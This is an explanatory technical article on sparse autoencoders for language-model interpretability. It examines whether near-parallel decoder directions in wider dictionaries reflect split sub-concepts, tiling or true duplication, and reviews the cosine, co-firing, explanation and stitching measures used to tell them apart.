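# Near-duplicate decoder directions in wide sparse autoencoders: do larger dictionaries split concepts or duplicate them?

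## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would a duplicated direction be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned during training. Researchers choose the dictionary's size. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a very small model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reached 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reached 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

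In larger dictionaries, some directions are almost parallel. They may represent different things that the language model distinguishes, or they may be duplicates. The answer affects what researchers can conclude from an SAE.

### Activations, concepts and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the list had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer. Examining neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand the layer, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

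The linear representation hypothesis offers another unit, a direction in the space of activations. According to the hypothesis, each concept has a direction, and the strength of the concept is the distance along it. A concept here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is mathematical" or "this text is in French". If two concepts are present with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, they contribute $s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2$ to the activation, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result on word vectors as evidence. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Under the hypothesis, the strength of a concept can depend on the text in a very complicated way, but the concepts' contributions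 to the activation must be a sum of their directions weighted by their strengths.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. Superposition means representing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which one concept produces a false signal along another's direction. Interference can stay tolerable because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions and any one piece of text involves few of the concepts. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, one of which represented five concepts in two dimensions by arranging them as the points of a pentagon. They were cautious about how much of this applies to real networks.

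Researchers can look up the directions in an artificial network of that kind. In a trained language model nobody knows them, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations. SAEs are one way to do this.

### The parts of an SAE

Write $x$ for an activation and $M$ for the width of the SAE, meaning the number of entries in its dictionary. The SAE computes

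$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into $M$ numbers, one for each of the SAE's hidden units, called latents. Each latent has an encoder vector, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with $x$ and adds a bias, so the result is high when the activation points the same way as the encoder vector. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets low results to zero. A latent whose value stays positive is active, or "fires".

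The second line is the decoder. Every latent also has a decoder vector $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each $d_i$ by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$. Most latents are zero on any given input, so the sum has few nonzero terms.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small, on average over a very large set of activations:

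$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many latents. This penalty matters because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so any activation can be written as a sum of dictionary entries in infinitely many ways, and only the preference for sparse sums narrows them down.

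Sparsity is commonly measured by L0, the number of latents active on an input, or L1, the sum of their activations. L0 is the quantity of interest, but it provides no useful gradient for training because a count does not change when the activations change slightly. The main designs differ in how they handle this problem.

- ReLU SAEs, the design of Bricken and colleagues, set negative totals to zero and penalize L1. The penalty applies to the size of the activations as well as to their number, so it pulls them all toward zero and weakens the reconstruction.
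- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, keep the $k$ largest totals on each input and discard the rest. L0 is then $k$ by construction, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the single input to the batch. With $k = 32$ and 4,096 activations in a batch, the 131,072 largest values survive, wherever they fall. In their experiments some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, so that the result for one input does not depend on what else is in the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.
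- Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold of its own, which training adjusts. This is the JumpReLU SAE. With a threshold of 0.5, a total of 0.4 becomes 0 and a total of 0.7 stays at 0.7. A ReLU latent could also screen out the 0.4, by lowering its bias by 0.5, but it would then return 0.2 in place of 0.7. The penalty is on L0 itself, and training uses an approximate gradient for it.

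The width of an SAE can overstate how much of the dictionary is in use, because some latents are dead, meaning they never fire on a large test set. Templeton and colleagues tested on ten million tokens and found that about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues used a different training recipe and got the share down to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. Any comparison between widths therefore has to account for how many latents are alive.

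### Why the decoder direction stands for the latent

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which need not point the same way. Researchers usually treat the decoder vector as the direction the latent represents. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength. The decoder's output is also a sum, of decoder vectors multiplied by latent values, so if a latent corresponds to a concept, its decoder vector is the natural estimate of that concept's direction. Researchers also use the decoder vector when they intervene, subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from an activation to remove latent $i$. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues could also combine a decoder vector with the model's output weights to find which next tokens the latent makes more likely.

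The encoder vector, by contrast, has to activate the latent for its own concept but not for overlapping ones, so it may have to point away from them. Bricken and colleagues saw this in three latents for base64, a scheme for writing data as a string of letters and digits. The three decoder vectors were similar. The encoder vectors were also similar, but the angles between them were larger, and one latent fired mostly on letters while another fired mostly on digits. Two latents can therefore add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction but fire on different text, and comparing only their decoder vectors won't reveal that difference.

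Only the direction of a decoder vector carries meaning, because its length is partly arbitrary. Doubling the vector and halving the latent's value gives the same reconstruction. With an L1 penalty, training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the decoder vectors, without improving the solution. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each value by the length of its decoder vector before applying the penalty. In both cases, the comparison should use the decoder direction, which is the decoder vector scaled to length one.

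Many papers call the latents "features" and then describe them as the model's own concepts. Shi and colleagues avoid that word for latents, reasoning that it still has to be shown that a latent matches a concept.

The standard measure of how close two directions are is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors of length one is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ both have length one, and their cosine similarity is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the second vector is $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ instead, the similarity is $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$.

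Near-duplicates are latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a stated threshold. The term refers only to geometry, so two near-duplicates may or may not mean the same thing. Random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity near zero. In 512 dimensions, it falls within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so a similarity of 0.9 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

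### What could happen when the width doubles

Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents has one latent for mathematical text, which fires on both algebra and geometry. A researcher then trains an SAE with 8,192 latents from scratch on the same activations. None of the new latents is derived from an old one, so the researcher has to look for counterparts by comparing the latents' directions or the text on which they fire. There are four possible findings.

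The best outcome is that the extra latents represent new concepts. The larger SAE still has a mathematics latent that fires on the same text as before, and its extra latents capture things that the smaller SAE left in its reconstruction error, such as chess notation. The direction for chess notation need not be close to the one for mathematics.

The old latent may instead have split, which in the strict sense means that several latents, each for a narrower concept, have replaced it. The larger SAE then has no general latent for mathematics, but has one for algebra and one for geometry. Their decoder directions are likely to be close together, since algebra and geometry are both mathematics. Suppose the language model represents algebra as a shared mathematics direction plus a component of its own that is 0.3 times as long, and geometry in the same way, with all three components perpendicular.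 The cosine similarity between the algebra and geometry directions is then $1/(1 + 0.3^2)$, or about 0.92, so two real sub-concepts would produce a pair of near-duplicates. Bricken and colleagues report something like this, where narrower latents in wider dictionaries replaced a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose.

In tiling, several latents cover a property that varies continuously. Mathematical text, for example, varies in difficulty from school arithmetic to research papers, and a language model might represent difficulty by gradually rotating the activation through a 90-degree arc. A latent adds one fixed direction, so it can fit only a small part of the arc well, and the SAE needs several latents to cover the whole arc. Four latents spaced evenly from end to end are 30 degrees apart, so neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. With eight latents, the gap is about 13 degrees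 and the similarity is 0.97. Each latent fires on somewhat different text, and a person could give each one a plausible label, such as "undergraduate mathematics". But the boundaries between latents come from the dictionary, and a dictionary of a different width would put them elsewhere.

The last possibility is duplication, where two latents represent mathematics with no difference in meaning. They might fire together, each adding $d$ to the reconstruction where the old latent added $2d$, so the sum is the same. Or one might fire on some mathematical passages and the other on the rest, with no meaningful difference between the two groups. Perfect copies would have a cosine similarity of 1, but imperfect training could easily leave them at 0.92, the same value as for algebra and geometry in the example above.

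A real dictionary can contain all four outcomes at once, and the boundaries between them may be less clear than this. Bricken and colleagues traced their technical-writing latents from smaller dictionaries to larger ones and found that the latents did not form a simple tree, because they both split and merged from one size to the next.

### Reading the dictionary as a list of concepts

The difference matters most to someone who treats an SAE as an inventory of the model's concepts, where a latent for mathematics shows that the model represents mathematics and 8,192 latents mean roughly 8,192 concepts. If the larger SAE has split its mathematics latent, the inventory is more detailed and the new entries are correct, but the general concept no longer has its own entry. If it has duplicated the latent, the inventory lists one concept twice. With tiling, the inventory might list one concept eight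 times under different labels, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model sorts mathematics into eight grades.

The same uncertainty affects anyone who uses a single latent as a detector. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, the main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script latent fired on each of them instead. Merging the two would repair the detector, but if they represent sub-concepts rather than duplicates, it would also erase a distinction that the model makes.

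Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE of unlimited width would return some ideal set of concepts, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small SAE summarizes this set. Near-duplicates in a wider SAE would then be finer distinctions between concepts. This may be true of many latents, but widening an SAE cannot by itself confirm it. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE in which one latent fires on each input. It could have a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly while revealing no structure. Shi and colleagues point out that even in dictionaries of ordinary size, replacing one latent with several narrower ones can improve the training loss when there are no further concepts to find.

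## How can a duplicate be told from a sub-concept?

Researchers usually start with the cosine similarity of decoder directions, because they can compute it from the SAE's weights without running any text through the language model. High similarity makes a pair of latents worth examining, but both duplicates and sub-concepts can have it. To tell them apart, researchers also have to check when the latents fire and whether the difference between them affects the language model's behavior.

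### How close would chance bring two directions?

A latent's nearest neighbor is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. A wide dictionary has many latents, so even if their directions were random, the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor would be somewhat above zero.

Take $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions. The cosine between any two of them is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the chance that it exceeds a value $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is then about $N e^{-dt^2/2}$. This number falls to one at

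$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

which is approximately the cosine of the nearest neighbor. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of 262,144 latents, the formula gives about 0.10. Doubling the width barely changes this, because the width enters only through its logarithm. Even the closest of all 34 billion pairs in such a dictionary would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance cannot explain pairs at 0.7 or 0.9.

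Trained directions are somewhat closer together than random ones, however. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, took random blocks of 1,536 latents from a TopK SAE for GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations. They matched each latent in one block to its nearest neighbor in another and found an average cosine of about 0.2. The formula for random directions gives 0.14. The dictionary's own typical values are therefore a better baseline than the formula, although both are far below the thresholds researchers use for near-duplicates.

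### Why a high cosine leaves the question open

The example of algebra and geometry in the previous section was one case of a general formula. Suppose that several sub-concepts share a parent direction $p$ of length one. Each adds a component of its own, of length $r$, which is perpendicular to $p$ and to the components of its siblings. Two siblings then have the vectors $p + r u_1$ and $p + r u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length one. Their dot product is 1, because all the other products are zero, and each vector has length $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. Their cosine is therefore

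$$\cos = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

A latent for the parent concept, pointing along $p$, has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ with each child. The cosine between siblings is the square of this.

| Length of own component, $r$ | Cosine between siblings | Cosine between parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1/10 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Real sub-concepts can therefore look like copies. A space of 2,304 dimensions can also hold hundreds of siblings under one parent, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between every pair. The formula shows only that such families are possible, and how small $r$ gets in real models has to be measured.

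One measured family fits the formula quite well. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the image model CLIP with a method that replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input. One dictionary had a latent for golden retrievers, and a dictionary four times as wide had six counterparts for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Their cosines with the original latent were 0.65 to 0.75. Squaring these gives 0.42 to 0.56, and the six latents had cosines of about 0.5 with one another, too low to count as near-duplicates at any of the usual thresholds. But the training method penalizes similar directions that are active on the same input, which tends to push them apart, so siblings in an ordinary SAE could well be closer.

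### Counting near-duplicates

For a whole dictionary, Mudide and colleagues report the nearest-neighbor cosine averaged over all latents and the share of latents whose nearest-neighbor cosine exceeds 0.9. The average rises when directions become more similar in general, but a small number of copies barely changes it. If 5% of latents have a nearest neighbor at 0.98 and the rest have one at 0.3, the average is only 0.33. The share above 0.9 would be 5% in this case, but it excludes pairs at 0.89 and counts a latent with one close neighbor the same as a latent with fifty.

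Their experiment is a useful check on the second measure because they had reason to expect duplication. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary into groups, called experts, and sends each activation to only one of them, so a concept that occurs in activations sent to different experts needs a latent in each. The share above 0.9 was about zero in ordinary TopK SAEs and between 5% and 10% in Switch SAEs.

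Some papers instead report the share of all pairs above a threshold, which gives much smaller numbers. If every latent in a dictionary of 65,536 has exactly one near-duplicate, the share of latents with a near-duplicate is 100%, but the share of pairs that are near-duplicates is about 0.0015%. Readers comparing two papers need to know which share each one reports.

The count of duplicates also depends on the threshold. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use 0.7 as their main threshold and repeat the analysis from 0.6 to 0.9. By the sibling formula, a threshold of 0.9 admits sub-concepts whose own component is up to a third as long as the shared one. At 0.7 the limit is about two thirds, so the count may include latents that differ substantially. A threshold that suits one model may also not suit another. To decide whether a latent in a larger SAE had a counterpart in a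 smaller one, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploratory analysis.

Choi and colleagues object to using a single threshold and to counting pairs without identifying groups of mutually similar latents. They instead use complete-linkage clustering, which merges two clusters only if every pair of latents in the merged cluster has a cosine above the threshold. This prevents chains of similar pairs from grouping dissimilar latents. If latent A has a cosine of 0.9 with B, and B has 0.9 with C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 0.62. A method that needed only one similar pair to merge clusters would group all three, while complete linkage at 0.9 would not. They run the clustering at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, count every latent that shares a cluster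 with another, and average the four counts.

The average depends less on one arbitrary choice, but it is harder to interpret. A pair at 0.65 counts at one of the four thresholds, while a pair at 0.95 counts at all of them, so an average of 1,000 duplicated latents could mean 1,000 latents in very close pairs or 4,000 in loose ones. Clustering also cannot identify tiling. The eight latents that covered a 90-degree arc in the previous section were 13 degrees apart, so even at 0.9 the method would put neighbors into small clusters and count them as duplicated. The boundaries between these clusters would be arbitrary because the arc has no natural divisions.

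All of these counts require a check for dead neighbors. A dead latent still has a decoder vector, and if that vector is parallel to a live latent's, the pair looks like duplication even though only one of the two contributes to reconstructions. Dead latents can also distort the average the other way if their vectors are left roughly random. Choi and colleagues remove every latent that fires on fewer than one input in a million before they cluster. Zhang and Wang drop pairs in which either latent never fires in their sample. Both rules need enough text, since a latent for a rare concept may look dead in a small sample. A live neighbor is not necessarily a duplicate, because the check measures only whether it fires, not which inputs it fires on.

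### Decoders or encoders?

One reason to use the decoder vector, given in the first section, is that it estimates the concept's direction. Zhang and Wang add two arguments against using the encoder to measure redundancy.

Their first argument is that a language model's activations cluster around a common mean direction, so an encoder vector close to that mean, say within 40 degrees, would make its latent fire on nearly every input. Since the SAE has to be sparse, training keeps encoder vectors almost perpendicular to the mean, and they found angles near 90 degrees in practice. An encoder vector's direction therefore partly serves to keep the latent from firing, and it need not match the concept's direction. The argument is most convincing for concepts whose directions have a sizable component along the mean. If a concept's direction is already perpendicular to the mean, the argument doesn't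 rule out an encoder vector that lines up with it.

The second argument is that sparsity already discourages duplicate encoders. If two latents have the same encoder vector and the same bias, they fire on the same inputs with the same strength. A single latent with the decoder vector $d_i + d_j$ would give the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent. Merging latents that have similar decoders but fire at different times would not reduce the number active at once, so training does not directly penalize such pairs. This argument concerns the number of active latents, and it can fail under an L1 penalty. If decoder vectors have fixed length, merging two latents that are parallel in both encoder and decoder does not lower the L1 penalty, because the merged latent has to be twice as active.

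These are good reasons to search for candidate pairs using the decoders, but the encoders are still informative once a pair is found. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on an input. Among pairs above 0.7, the encoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.43 in the top quarter of this ranking and 0.66 in the rest, so the top-quarter pairs probably differ more in when they fire.

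### Comparing when the latents fire

The simplest comparison uses only whether each latent is active. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which two latents fire, their overlap, called the Jaccard index, is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 if the latents always fire together and 0 if they never do. It can be low even when two latents are closely related. Suppose a general latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrower one fires on 100 of those. Their Jaccard index is only 0.1. Dividing the number of joint firings by the number of firings of the rarer latent gives 1, which shows that the narrower latent never fires without the general one.

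O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of this second measure to group latents into families. They trained SAEs on numerical representations of the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers, with one vector for each abstract. For latents $i$ and $j$, they computed

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} A_{jk}, \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_k h_{ik} h_{jk}$$

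where $k$ runs over the abstracts, $h_{ik}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on abstract $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. $C_{ij}$ counts joint firings, and they divided it by the number of times latent $i$ fires. In the astronomy families, the parent fired with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Some of this pattern follows from the method, which builds the families out of the strongest co-firing links. Still, it shows why a low overlap does not rule out duplication or establish it. Siblings for distinct sub-topics rarely fire together, and neither do two copies that divide one topic between them at random.

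$D_{ij}$ also takes the strength of the activations into account. Dividing it by $\sqrt{D_{ii} D_{jj}}$ gives the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations, which can distinguish latents even when they fire on the same tokens. If two latents fire on the same two tokens, one with strengths 4 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 4, their Jaccard index is 1 but their activation similarity is 0.47. Like overlap, activation similarity is zero for any pair that never fires together, so it has the same weakness when two latents take turns.

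Zhang and Wang describe such a pair in an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on the definite article and the other mainly on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder vectors and 0.21 between their encoder vectors. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, giving a Jaccard index of 0.019.

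To test whether the two decoder directions affect the model in the same way, the researchers added each one, at equal length, to activations where neither latent was firing. Across 18 prompts, they measured the model's score for one fixed next token. The directions raised the score by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, and the overall changes they produced had a cosine of 0.94. The model evidently responded mostly to what the two directions have in common, at least on these prompts.

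Zhang and Wang use "sharding" to describe this spread of one direction over several latents that fire in different contexts. It may not be duplication in the sense used here, because articles and possessives are different grammatical categories. The intervention compares what the latents write, not when they fire, so it could not have detected a meaningful difference in their firing.

This pair's pattern is fairly common. In 21.5% of a wider sample of pairs with aligned decoders, the two latents fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired largely at positions where the other also fired, as a latent for a narrower concept would with one for a general concept.

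### Comparing written explanations

Firing patterns show whether two latents respond to different text, but not whether the difference is meaningful. To judge this, researchers often have a language model write an explanation of each latent from the passages on which it fires most strongly. A second model converts the explanations into vectors, and the cosine between the vectors measures how similar the explanations are.

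This adds some meaning to the comparison but also several sources of error. The explanations describe the strongest activations, so they may miss a difference that appears only in the weaker ones. An algebra latent and a geometry latent may both get the short explanation "mathematical text". Conversely, arbitrary slices of a tiled concept can get plausible and distinct labels. Zhang and Wang themselves caution that language models produce noisy explanations.

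Testing each explanation separately doesn't solve the problem. O'Neill and colleagues gave a language model a latent's explanation and asked it to predict whether the latent would fire on each of six abstracts. The latent did fire on three of them, and the other three were chosen at random from abstracts on which it did not. The explanation "mathematical text" could score well for both an algebra latent and a geometry latent, since most of the non-firing abstracts would have nothing to do with mathematics. To separate such a pair, the test of each latent has to use passages on which the other fires.

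### Does decoder similarity track meaning?

Two studies have compared decoder cosine with measures that depend on text. Leask and colleagues compared latents from a 768-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small with latents from a 1,536-latent SAE for the same model. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87). The two latents in one pair, with a cosine of 0.99, fired strongly on the same passages and made similar next tokens more likely. Leask and colleagues preferred decoder cosine partly because it takes less computation.

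This is strong evidence that decoder cosine can find counterparts in different dictionaries, but the result may not hold within a single dictionary. Two separate SAEs each have to reconstruct the same activations, so a latent for mathematics in one and its counterpart in the other should fire together. Two latents in the same SAE contribute to a single reconstruction, and training for sparsity discourages them from firing together. The article and possessive latents, for example, have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but almost no overlap, which a researcher would not expect from comparisons between SAEs.

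Zhang and Wang compared decoder cosine with the similarity of written explanations for 95,206 within-dictionary pairs from 136 SAEs. The Spearman correlation was moderate, at 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, and the trend was similar whether the explanations came from passages of 8 tokens or 64. Some of the disagreement between the two measures must come from noise in the explanations.

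Zhang and Wang conclude that decoder cosine is a defensible proxy for meaning, which seems right if "meaning" covers related concepts as well as identical ones. Algebra and geometry, for example, have similar explanations, so a family of sub-concepts would produce the same positive correlation as a set of duplicates. Zhang and Wang also limited the analysis to pairs with "sufficiently distinct decoder directions", which may have excluded the closest pairs, where duplication is most likely.

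The evidence for combining measures is less formal. O'Neill and colleagues found latents that recurred in SAEs of different sizes, with very high decoder cosine similarity, very similar activations and nearly the same explanation. Agreement on all three is much stronger evidence that two latents represent the same thing than agreement on any one. Choi and colleagues checked their comparison of seven training methods by matching latents between runs in two ways, once by decoder direction and once by average activation on 50,000 images. The methods ranked in almost the same order both times, though two that were close together traded places when scored on decoder similarity. But agreement about averages over a whole dictionary does not guarantee agreement about a particular pair.

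### A test for two latents at a cosine of 0.95

Suppose two latents, A and B, have a decoder cosine of 0.95 in an SAE with 262,144 latents for Gemma 2 2B. With random directions, a latent's nearest neighbor would have a cosine of about 0.10, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If A and B are siblings, each has a component of its own about 0.23 times as long as the one they share. If one is the parent of the other, the child's own component is about a third as long as the shared one. The remaining steps test whether such a component exists and whether it matters.

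1. Check that both latents are alive. The researcher runs 20 million tokens through the model and counts firings. Fewer than 20 would make a latent dead by the one-in-a-million rule. Here A fires 10,000 times and B fires 8,000 times.

2. Count the joint firings. If there are 7,500, the Jaccard index is 0.71 and the latents mostly work together. The next thing to examine is the ratio of their activations. If B is always about 0.8 times as active as A, B adds no information and the two are duplicates on that text. If the ratio changes with the content, the pair may be encoding a distinction through its relative strengths. If instead nearly all of B's firings fall within A's, B may be a narrower concept, and the researcher should ask what sets its passages apart from A's other passages.

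3. If the latents rarely fire together, test whether anyone can predict which one fires. The researcher writes an explanation for each latent from one set of passages, then mixes new passages from both and asks a person or a language model to assign them. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy near 50% on a large sample suggests duplication, although a better explanation might still reveal a difference. Accuracy of 90% shows that the latents divide the text in a way that a reader can recognize. It does not yet show that the language model uses the division.

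4. Remove the difference and see whether the model's predictions change. The researcher replaces both decoder directions with the one halfway between them, adjusting the activations to fit as well as possible. For a contribution that pointed exactly along A or B, this loses 2.5% of its squared length. A loss that small may hardly affect the reconstruction error even if the lost part is what separates algebra from geometry, so the researcher should look at the model's next-token predictions instead. As a control, the researcher makes random changes of the same size. If replacing the directions harms the predictions no more than the random changes do, merging the latents loses nothing detectable. If it harms them clearly more, the model uses the difference.

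5. Look for further neighbors and train the SAE again. A difference that the model uses could still be a position on a continuous scale. If A and B belong to a chain of latents whose activations rise and fall in order, and the boundaries between them move when the researcher changes the random starting weights or the width, tiling is the more likely explanation. If the same two groups of passages come back each time, A and B are probably real sub-concepts.

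## What do the extra latents of a larger dictionary represent?

Some extra latents in a wider SAE capture information that a smaller SAE missed, while others represent what the smaller one already captured, usually in finer detail. Researchers noticed both kinds in the first large dictionaries and have since estimated how common each is by moving latents from one SAE into another. They have also trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random starting weights to see which latents recur.

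### Early examples

The term "feature splitting" dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths for the same one-layer model. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 text, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Two of the three were the letter and digit latents from the first section, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the passages on which each of the three latents fired most strongly, and only the third latent's passages contained readable text.

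There is also a reason for the split between letters and digits. The model's tokenizer combines adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore gives digits a much lower score as the next token than the letter latent does. The two latents predict mostly the same tokens and could easily be mistaken for duplicates, but the difference between them carries information about the next token.

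The same was true of the latents for "the" in technical writing. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the scores of generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra raised those of "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

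Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. The smallest dictionary had latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because the model could predict what follows a given token without using the layer under study. Larger dictionaries had many "P" latents, each for a different context and with a different effect on the next-token prediction, and the single latent had apparently been a blend of these.

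In 2024, Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in their SAE with one million latents became two in the SAE with four million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco latents, with no counterpart in that region of the smallest SAE.

Whether a concept got a latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and the larger SAEs had latents for rarer ones. An SAE had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly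 one occurrence in 12 million words. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

However, a concept can be present in the reconstruction without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A New York City latent in a wider SAE would then be new to the dictionary but add little information. To tell whether a new latent adds information, we need to measure what the smaller SAE was missing.

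### Stitching latents from one SAE into another

Leask and colleagues developed such a measurement, called SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the one before, from 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared SAEs of neighboring sizes.

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar decoder direction.
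2. They added the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE without any retraining. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, the new one is $\hat{x} + f_{\text{new}}(x)\,d_{\text{new}}$.
3. They measured the change in the mean squared error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied something that was missing, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the reconstruction now contains the same information twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.
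4. They swapped reconstruction latents in instead of adding them. To do this, they linked latents in the two SAEs whose cosine was above a threshold, and replaced each linked group from the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used the cosine to sort latents into the two groups. The thresholds from the previous section, 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, are roughly where adding a latent switches from reducing the error to increasing it.

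A simple calculation may explain why the threshold for GPT-2 Small is near 0.7. Suppose the activation contains the new latent's direction $v$ with strength 1, and the closest latent in the smaller SAE has direction $u$, with a cosine of $c$ between them. The best approximation using $u$ alone is $c\,u$, which leaves a squared error of $1 - c^2$. Adding $v$ makes the reconstruction too large by $c\,u$, for a squared error of $c^2$. The new latent therefore helps when $c^2 < 1 - c^2$, or when $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. If three perpendicular latents in the smaller SAE have the same cosine with $v$, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.41 for each cosine. This may be one reason Gemma 2 2B needed a lower threshold.

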